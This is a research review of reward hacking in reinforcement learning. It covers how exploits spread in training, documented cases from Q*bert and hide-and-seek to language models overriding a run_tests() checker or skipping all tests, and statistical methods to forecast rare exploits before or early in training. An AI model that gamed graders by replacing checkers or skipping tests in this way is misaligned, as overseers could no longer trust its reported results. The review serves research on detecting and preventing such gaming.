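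The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and Meinke calls several of the model's other assumptions unrealistic. In the model, for example, getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking rollouts at all, though in practice they probably need the same skills. One reader of the post objected that thinking about the grader takes effort, and that a policy shouldn't acquire the habit if the skills it relies on would be enough on their own. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, so wide transfer isn't specific to reward-seeking. Meinke proposes testing the model on small language models in which experimenters can set the success rates and measure transfer directly.

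Meinke notes that the argument covers other patterns of reasoning that help on enough of the training tasks, so the model extends to exploits. An exploit that makes every comparison return "equal" works on almost any programming problem, whereas an honest solution to one problem may help little with the next. Each success with the exploit would then reinforce the same habit, while honest successes would reinforce many separate skills. Khalifa and colleagues found some transfer of this kind in models that learned to tamper with arithmetic puzzles and then cheated more on ordinary programming problems.

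### Trait Selection Decomposition

To apply such a model to a real run, researchers need to measure what is making a behaviour more common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues address this in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait, meaning any property of the model's behaviour, more or less common. They report that it held up in experiments across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework is meant to settle disputes about why a trait spreads, which so far rest mostly on qualitative arguments, and to identify which pressure is responsible for a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause.

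Evolutionary biology has a standard decomposition of this kind, the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* sets out. It splits the change in a trait's rate r into two terms:

$$\Delta r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,d\,]}{\bar w}.$$

For a policy, z can be 1 if a rollout contains the trait and 0 otherwise, and d is the change in z. An update multiplies the weight of each type of rollout by a factor w, whose average is w̄. The first term on the right is selection, the part of the change that occurs because rollouts with the trait gain more weight than others. The second is transmission, the part that comes from changes in the rollouts themselves.

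Suppose 1% of rollouts contain an exploit, and an update gives those rollouts a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.005 and the selection term is 0.0049, so the exploit rate rises to about 1.5%. Suppose the same update also teaches the policy to edit test files for legitimate reasons, and this turns 0.2% of honest rollouts into exploits. The transmission term then adds 0.002, and the rate reaches about 1.7%.

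The selection and transmission terms are worth separating because they respond to different remedies. Removing the exploit's reward would bring the selection term to zero but leave the transmission term almost unchanged, so the exploit could keep spreading through what the policy learns elsewhere. Selection can also favor a trait that doesn't cause the reward. If a turn of phrase often accompanies the exploit, the phrase becomes more likely too, even though the grader ignores it.

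*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* cautions that the Price equation is a form of accounting, not a law of evolution. Because it holds for any change, whatever the cause, it can be used to attribute the effect of the last update but not to forecast the next one without a rule for how w and the transmission term will change. The three growth laws supply such rules for the simplest case, but their estimates of how long an exploit with a starting probability of 0.1% takes to spread differ by a factor of up to 70.

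Measuring selection and transmission separately could also help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The hypothesis is plausible because variety reduces the share of rollouts in which a narrow trick can earn reward. If 10,000 rollouts all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all of them, and so can a strategy that works everywhere. If the rollouts are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can earn reward in only 100 rollouts, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 10,000.

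Developers often add environments, partly so that a model can't succeed by memorising the quirks of a few. If the hypothesis is right, this would suppress exploits that depend on one environment's flaws but help those that depend on a flaw many environments share, such as a test file that the model can edit.

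## Documented exploits and the obstacles they crossed

Reports of reward hacking usually describe the exploit but seldom how training led to it. Clark and Amodei, for example, reported how well the CoastRunners boat scored but not how much training it needed before it settled in the lagoon. For a few exploits, researchers have published the algorithm, the amount of training and some intermediate results. These details suggest which of four cases applies: no obstacle between ordinary behaviour and the exploit, a low starting probability, penalised intermediate steps, or behaviour that the policy couldn't produce. Very few researchers have measured the reward for partial versions of an exploit, so most of the classifications below are inferences from the rules of the environment.

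### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, an Atari game, the player hops between cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play this and seven other games. In each round of this method, they made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each copy's weights and had each copy play one game. The next network was a weighted average of the 50 best-scoring copies.

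One of the resulting policies completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit, but the game didn't move on to the second level. Kotaku reports that players have reproduced the bug, and that it depends on stepping on certain blocks before the level changes. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, didn't know this version's code but thought the behaviour didn't look right.

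Judging by the scores, one of the three runs with the main settings seems to have found the bug, though Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't state how many did. At the end of training, the three runs averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 test games. After a fifth of the training time, none had averaged more than 8,000, so the run that found the bug probably learned to exploit it later. Even the successful policy scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how long the player stood still at the start.

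The obstacle was probably that the policy was unlikely to perform the exploit at the start of training. Changing the cubes' colours earns points, so training favoured completing the first level. The exploit then required particular hops at a particular moment, and nothing suggests that getting only some of them right earned any points. This is an inference, because nobody scored partial versions of the sequence.

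The evolution strategy also had no simple way to preserve an exploit that one copy found by chance. It ranks the copies by score, so the best copy gets the same weight whether it leads by one point or a million. That weight is about 8% of the total, so its random change enters the next network at about 8% of its original size. For the exploit to survive, the averaged network, or enough of its noisy copies, had to keep triggering the bug.

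Another policy learned to lure an enemy to the edge of the platform and jump off. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the policy repeated the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues selected networks only by points, and they let training games continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. If they had ended each game at the first death, the cycle could never have repeated. Their choice therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty for losing a life as an intermediate step.

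### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each timestep, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching objects. The teams learned with PPO by playing each other, and the same series of strategies emerged in three independent runs.

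| Strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb into shelters with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |

Box surfing, unlike climbing a ramp, depends on a flaw in the simulation. Agents can move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box moves with an agent that stands on it and grips it. The seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

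For the first 110 million episodes, seekers had little reason to surf, because they could carry a ramp to the shelter. Surfing became advantageous only when the hiders took the ramps away, and it then took another 270 million episodes to emerge. A forecast made from the first 100 million episodes would have relied on reward measurements from a period when surfing offered almost no advantage.

Baker and colleagues write that only a very specific set of actions with tools increases the reward, which fairly describes a plateau. Calling the obstacle a plateau is still an inference, because they didn't measure how often seekers completed parts of the sequence. Their counts show when a strategy became established but not when an agent first found it, so nobody can tell how long discovery took and how long the strategy then took to spread.

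The number of samples per update affected whether the teams reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps. The usual batch contained 64,000 short stretches of play. With 32,000, the teams needed only slightly more episodes to reach that stage. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it in the number of episodes allowed, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. A simple sighting calculation, which counts only the total number of episodes, would not predict this difference. Perhaps small batches made the updates so noisy that the teams lost what they had learned from rare successes, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

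More varied environments also produced more strategies. Baker and colleagues compared seven versions of the game. The seekers learned to surf in all three versions with randomly placed walls and in none of the four without walls. Random layouts may sometimes have put a box, a ramp and a shelter so close together that surfing took only a short sequence of actions.

A variant of the game comes closest to an experiment on valleys. Seekers earned points by collecting food, hiders lost the same number, and only the hiders could move during the first half of each episode. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The game penalized hiders for going too close to the outer wall, in order to keep them near the food, but building the trap practically required them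 to go there.

| When the fine applied | Samples before the trap emerged |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion |
| Only after the seekers could move | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

Penalising steps towards the trap made it take four times as long to emerge but didn't prevent it. The three versions ended in slightly different strategies. Under the strictest penalty, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away, which let them avoid part of the valley.

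### Abrupt changes with network size

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote flawed proxy rewards and trained learners of varying capability on them. They used four environments: simulated traffic, a simulated response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Of the nine proxy rewards, some gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a related quantity, and one measured it in only part of the environment.

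Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the policy's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some size and the behaviour changed in kind, which they call a phase transition. Three of these transitions occurred in traffic simulations and one in the COVID-19 simulation.

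They checked three other kinds of capability on one environment each:

| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations (more random testing for infection) | COVID-19 | No clear change | Tended to fall slightly |

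The Riverraid result came from a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Pan and colleagues varied network size using what appears to be the same proxy and found no misalignment. A comparison of network sizes at one training length can therefore miss hacking that longer training would produce.

The clearest phase transition involved cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars by slowing the traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This kept the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

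Standing still is simple enough that even a small network can probably do it, so the fourth obstacle is unlikely. A valley is plausible, because a car that merges more slowly makes the cars behind it brake, which lowers the average speed, while a car that never merges doesn't slow anyone down. This too is an inference, since Pan and colleagues didn't score intermediate policies. Each point in their comparison is a separately trained network, so the phase transitions show at what network size the behaviour changed, but not when it changed during training.

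With a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting, some Riverraid policies exploited a bug that nobody had planted. The bug held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so the plane survived without flying anywhere.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree would not have revealed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 rollouts, once in the first 1% of training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. Only the motorway proxy correlated negatively with the true reward; the others that led to hacking correlated positively, even after training.

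### Detecting the changed policies

Since the phase transitions came with little warning, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify a policy that had gone wrong. The detector compares the action probabilities of an unknown policy with those of a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable results, in the same situations. They measured the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and summarised each rollout by the mean or range of the differences. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

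| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

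Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a developer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't know which detector to trust. The samples are also small. The 81% in the first row means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. These detectors need a finished policy, so they could flag one before deployment but couldn't predict the result of a training run.

### One exploit for every problem, or twenty-six

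The language-model cases include a better measurement of the starting probability. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 LeetCode programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace this function by including its own with the same name. A solution that passed the checker earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned 0.5.

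Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of rollouts. Wong and colleagues then ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of 16. In every run without safeguards, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, where the checking function had a different name, the trained models exploited the loophole 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the checker.

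If the starting rate stayed the same, a run would have an even chance of containing such an attempt after three steps and a 95% chance after 13. Not every attempt earns the reward, but even if only one in ten did, the run would have an even chance of containing a rewarded attempt after about 30 steps. Most of the 80 to 100 steps therefore probably went into making the exploit more common rather than finding it.

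Partial attempts also seem to have carried no penalty, because a solution that fails the model's own tests gets the same reward as any other wrong solution. Programmers often write tests beside their code, and a model that does this for ordinary reasons but names the function run_tests() has already replaced the checker. One form of the exploit that Wong and colleagues observed checked only the examples in the problem statement. The obstacle was thus a low starting probability, with no valley of lower reward to cross. Wong and colleagues measured the probability but did not test whether there was a valley.

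Other loopholes and wordings also led to hacking within 200 steps, though Wong and colleagues ran each of these only once. When a single sentence in the prompt explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, the trained model hacked in about 21% of cases instead of 79%, even though the loophole was still open.

EleutherAI found the opposite with larger models of the same family, which hardly learned its 26 types of exploit unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers tried the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, several hyperparameters, different mixtures of exploits, and giving the model a second attempt with feedback on its first. In one published run, their measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward. Many apparent hacks in that run were faulty attempts at real solutions that passed because the tests were too weak.

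EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily generalize hacking from one problem to another. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The Qwen models could therefore produce many of these exploits, which suggests that the obstacle was a low starting probability rather than a lack of ability.

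The environments' design may explain as much as the model does. In the LeetCode environment, one trick works on every problem, so it could earn a reward in any of the 20,480 rollouts in the first 80 steps. In EleutherAI's environment, each checker is vulnerable to only one type of exploit. If the types were equally common, a given type could earn a reward in only about 790 of 20,480 rollouts. A trick tried in 0.09% of rollouts would then succeed, on average, about 18 times in the first environment and less than once in the second.

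Results for GPT-OSS differ between environments too. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, it never learned the exploits without hints in the prompt, even after reading documents about them. But Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, discovered their first exploits fairly easily without documents or hints. They used a wider range of environments and a curriculum meant to encourage exploration. They designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every problem, but both models found one that did, though it didn't become dominant before training ended.

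In one environment, SWE-Fixer, GPT-OSS learned to change the test settings so that every test was skipped, but Kimi never found this exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Kimi hacked less from the start and that they had trouble finding good training settings for it. Either could explain why Kimi didn't find the exploit, so the obstacle is unknown.

### The obstacles compared

| Exploit | Algorithm | When it appeared | Likely obstacle | Basis |
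|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert scoring bug | Evolution strategy | After the first fifth of training, apparently in one of three runs | Low starting probability | Inferred |
| Q\*bert enemy-baiting | Evolution strategy | Not reported | Low starting probability, with little or no valley | Inferred |
| Box surfing | PPO | 380 million episodes | Low starting probability | Inferred |
| Trapping the seekers | PPO | 35 to 140 billion samples | Penalised intermediate steps | Delay measured, valley inferred |
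| Stopping on the slip road | PPO | Above a certain network size | Penalised intermediate steps | Inferred |
| Replacing run_tests() | GRPO | 80 to 100 steps | Low starting probability | Starting rate measured, lack of a valley inferred |
| EleutherAI's 26 types | Several variants of reinforcement learning | Very slowly, if at all | Low starting probability | Inferred |

A low starting probability is the most common obstacle in the table, but the table can't show how common each obstacle is in general. Exploits are reported mostly because some policy found them, so those that lie across a deep valley, or that no policy can produce, go unreported.

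### Missing failures and planted loopholes

Researchers studying reward hacking need models that hack, so they adjust their experiments until hacking appears. Wong and colleagues chose problems hard enough for hacking to emerge within a reasonable number of steps. Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking only after changing their training data. EleutherAI switched from Qwen to GPT-OSS because it prioritized producing hacking reliably. These choices are sensible for studying what happens after a model starts to hack, but they make the published success rate a poor estimate of how often models find loopholes during training.

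EleutherAI and Golechha et al. are unusual in publishing their failures. Other failures are known only second-hand. For example, Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without prompts or training documents about them. The published experiment by MacDiarmid et al. supplied such documents.

Even a moderate bias of this kind could mislead a forecaster. Suppose that training finds the loophole in 10% of vulnerable environments, and that researchers publish 90% of these successes but only 10% of the failures. Half of the published cases would then involve hacking, five times the true rate.

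Planted loopholes add a different bias, because the cases with the best data are the least like the flaws that a developer would overlook. Prime Intellect's keywords, Khalifa and colleagues' editable test file and the run_tests() function are flaws that experimenters chose because they could detect and count them. They could also measure the starting probability, since they knew what to look for. Nobody planted the Q\*bert bug, the physics of box surfing or the halted plane in Riverraid, and nobody measured their starting probabilities.

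### An abrupt change doesn't prove that a valley was crossed

Under the growth laws in the previous section, an exploit that grows steadily from a tiny probability stays invisible on an ordinary plot for most of the run, then seems to take over suddenly. A sudden takeover therefore doesn't show that the policy had been stuck behind a valley.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI measured the exploit rate while it was still very low. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of some exploits and counted how often it used other types at successive checkpoints. Because the training was supervised, the results show what gradual growth can look like but not how a model behaves during reinforcement learning.

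| Checkpoint | Share of attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.45% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 76 | 35% |
| 228 | 61% |

Someone who sampled 50 rollouts at each checkpoint would probably see no exploits up to checkpoint 15 and about 17 at checkpoint 76. Yet the rate had already risen nearly 40-fold by checkpoint 25.

Four of the more complicated types didn't appear until checkpoint 25, when their rate was 0.1%. But even these types may have been growing all along, because the researchers had made about 4,000 attempts on these problems at each earlier checkpoint, and zero successes in 4,000 attempts is compatible with any rate up to about 0.08%.

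Many of the early exploits also looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The model often reached an exploit through ordinary programming before it showed signs of planning one.

Gradual growth could also explain the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues reported. Suppose that an exploit starts at 0.1% of rollouts, that its odds grow exponentially, and that larger networks learn faster. If training ends just as a medium-sized network reaches 50%, a network that learns half as fast will end at 3%, and one that learns 1.5 times as fast will end at 97%. A smooth increase in learning speed would then look like a threshold in network size.

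Comparing repeated runs can partly test whether an exploit was delayed by the wait for a single rare event, such as one rollout that happens to complete the whole exploit, because such waits vary greatly between runs. If the average wait is 90 steps, the chance that a run takes between 80 and 100 steps is only about 8%, and the chance that three runs all do is about one in 1,800. Wong and colleagues, who used three runs per condition, saw the exploit take over within about that range every time, so waiting for one lucky rollout can't have been the main cause of the delay in their environment. In Q\*bert, by contrast, one run apparently found the bug and two didn't, which fits a rare event but also fits runs that committed early to different ways of playing.

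The spread of onset times can't rule out a valley that every run crosses the same way, for example by first learning a skill that makes the exploit easier. Settling that would require scoring partial versions of the exploit, which an experimenter could do for the run_tests() loophole with a few dozen short programs.

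## Estimating exploit probability in the starting model

Wong and colleagues could count the run_tests() exploit before training because it occurred in 0.09% of rollouts, or about one in 1,100. A rarer exploit may not turn up in any sample that a developer can afford, but an empty sample still limits how common the exploit can be. Setting the chance that n independent rollouts all miss it, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, to 5% gives an upper bound on its probability p with 95% confidence:

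$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 rollouts without the exploit, a forecaster can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%.

### The cost of ruling out an exploit

A training run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step has 51,200 rollouts. By the sighting formula given earlier, an exploit with a constant probability of 0.00001 has about a 40% chance of appearing in the run. Ruling out that probability requires 300,000 samples without the exploit, nearly six times the number of rollouts in the run.

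| Probability per rollout | Chance of appearing in the run | Clean samples needed to rule it out | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost certain | 3,000 | 0.06 times |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 30,000 | 0.6 times |
| 0.00001 | 40% | 300,000 | 6 times |
| 0.000001 | 5% | 3,000,000 | 59 times |

A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the run has at most a 5% chance of containing the exploit therefore needs about three million clean samples. The ratio of samples to rollouts is the same for longer runs, because doubling the number of rollouts halves the tolerable probability per rollout. Direct sampling works well for detecting exploits that would almost certainly appear in the run, but it requires too many samples to rule out those that might appear.

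A few sightings also leave the probability uncertain. Ten exploits in 10,000 rollouts are compatible with any p between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

### Importance sampling

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the same limit for chat models. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The paper suggests skewing the sample towards failures and then correcting for the skew.

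Importance sampling does this by drawing rollouts from a second model, called the proposal, which produces the exploit more often. The estimate from k rollouts is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} E(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

E(x) is 1 if rollout x contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would generate x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal would generate it. If 10 of 100 rollouts from the proposal contain the exploit, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the proposal to generate each of those ten, the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/100, or 0.00001. Sampling directly from the original model would take about a million rollouts to produce ten with the exploit.

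The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every exploit that the original model can. Its variance depends on the proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only exploits, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the true exploit probability and a single rollout would be enough, but nobody can build that proposal without already knowing how the model exploits the task.

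Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, approximate it by steering. They record a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. On 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

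That comparison was possible only for requests where ordinary sampling found some harmful answers, so it doesn't establish how accurate the method is when harmful answers are much rarer. Angell and colleagues also tested only models that answer without lengthy reasoning. A model that reasons first can reach the same exploit through many lines of reasoning, and the proposal has to cover the likely ones.

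### Reasoning interpolation

EleutherAI developed a proposal for models that reason, and tested it in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment described in the previous section, by estimating how often the studied model would use exploit types missing from its training examples. The method, reasoning interpolation, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the donor, on problems paired with exploiting solutions, with no reasoning in between.
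2. Let the donor reason before answering. It still produced a working exploit about 34% of the time, generally with reasoning that revealed the intention.
3. Take the opening words of the donor's reasoning from a successful exploit and put them at the start of the studied model's reasoning on the same problem.
4. Let the studied model finish. If it exploits the task, weight that success by the probability that the studied model would have written the opening itself, divided by the probability that the donor would.

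The donor never trained on reasoning text, so its reasoning should still resemble the studied model's. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Openings from a donor in another model family led to exploits almost as often, at 3.8%, but the studied model was far less likely to write them, with a typical probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−7</sup> for the related donor's openings. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits in only 0.5% of attempts.

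Even with the related donor, the early estimates were far too low:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit probability | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The last two estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because the formula doesn't limit the weights. At checkpoint 1, the measured rate is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but that is still 8,000 times the estimate. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, the estimate implies a 0.015% chance of at least one exploit, while the measured rate implies about 15 exploits. A developer relying on the estimate would have cleared the run, even though it was almost certain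 to sample exploits at the measured rate.

The early estimates failed because the donor's openings make the model think about cheating from the start, whereas most early exploits arose by accident from ordinary programming. Even at checkpoint 44, when most exploits did involve such reasoning, the first word revealing it typically came 41% of the way through. If a model exploits a task by accident once in 1,000 rollouts and deliberately once in a million, a proposal that samples almost only deliberate exploits gives an estimate of about one in a million. The estimate is still correct on average, because the proposal very occasionally produces an accidental exploit with an enormous weight, but seeing one would take more samples than anyone draws in practice.

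The results for four complicated exploit types are consistent with this explanation. A model is unlikely to stumble on these, since they involve steps like searching the checker's memory for the expected answer. At checkpoint 25, the estimate for them was 8.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. But the estimates for all types were improving by then, so the agreement is weak evidence.

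The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. It scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a type which passed 10% has a steeper slope than one which didn't, where guessing would score 0.5.

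| Source of the prediction | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It compared six cases in which an exploit emerged with ten in which it didn't. Only two of the ten came from the model that had trained on exploits. The other eight came from training on unrelated data, so 48 of the 60 possible pairs compared a model that was learning to exploit with one that wasn't. The training was also supervised, which made the learning curves much more predictable than in reinforcement learning. A developer would need to tell apart exploits within one reinforcement-learning run, where they all share the same prompts and training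 method. Measuring the slope also requires checkpoints from the run, so the method could at best give an early warning, not a forecast before training.

### Splitting a rare exploit into stages

Importance sampling can also fail to find any inputs that trigger the rare behavior. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small language models that produce a particular word for only one input in 100,000 to one in a billion. Two importance-sampling methods from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) search for inputs that trigger the word. For the rarest words, the methods often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

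Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. This could work for a policy with the five-step exploit from earlier sections, where each step has a probability of 0.1. A forecaster samples 1,000 rollouts, keeps the roughly 100 that take the first step, continues from those points to make 1,000 attempts at the second step, and repeats the process for the remaining steps. Multiplying the five measured shares gives an estimate near 0.00001. If the attempts at each step were independent, the 5,000 total attempts would give a typical error of about 21%, while direct sampling would need about 2.2 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

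The method only works if the forecaster can score partial progress. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write excessively long answers. Length suits the method because every slightly longer answer counts as progress. A pass/fail test doesn't measure partial progress, so the forecaster must already know the exploit's steps to score progress toward it.

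The best method also depends on which errors matter most. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. Someone deciding whether a run is safe from an exploit may reasonably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

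### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A starting probability is an average over prompts, and the probabilities for individual prompts can differ enormously. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

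An exploit might have a probability of 1% on one of 1,000 training prompts and almost never occur on the rest. Its average probability is then 0.00001, and it again has a 40% chance of appearing in the 51,200-rollout run. A forecaster who tests only 100 of the prompts has a 90% chance of leaving out the one that elicits the exploit, however many rollouts they sample from each.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the riskiest prompts in a large set from a small sample of it. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For each prompt they estimate the probability p that a response shows the behaviour in question, and convert it into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for high scores

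$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n \approx -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

where ψ<sub>n</sub> is the score that one prompt in n exceeds and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has a p above 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 has a p above 10<sup>−4</sup>, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

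Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

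Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling. This shortcut looks unpromising for exploits, because in EleutherAI's last comparison in the table above, the probability of example exploits directly after the prompt predicted no better than guessing. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled each prompt 100 or 500 times. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but a developer would again have to sample each prompt many times.

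Later tests of the extrapolation gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the estimates from 30% of them closely predicted the worst case among the rest. That was a favourable test, because rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast did worst, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. They fitted the line to samples of 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, which may account for part of the difference.

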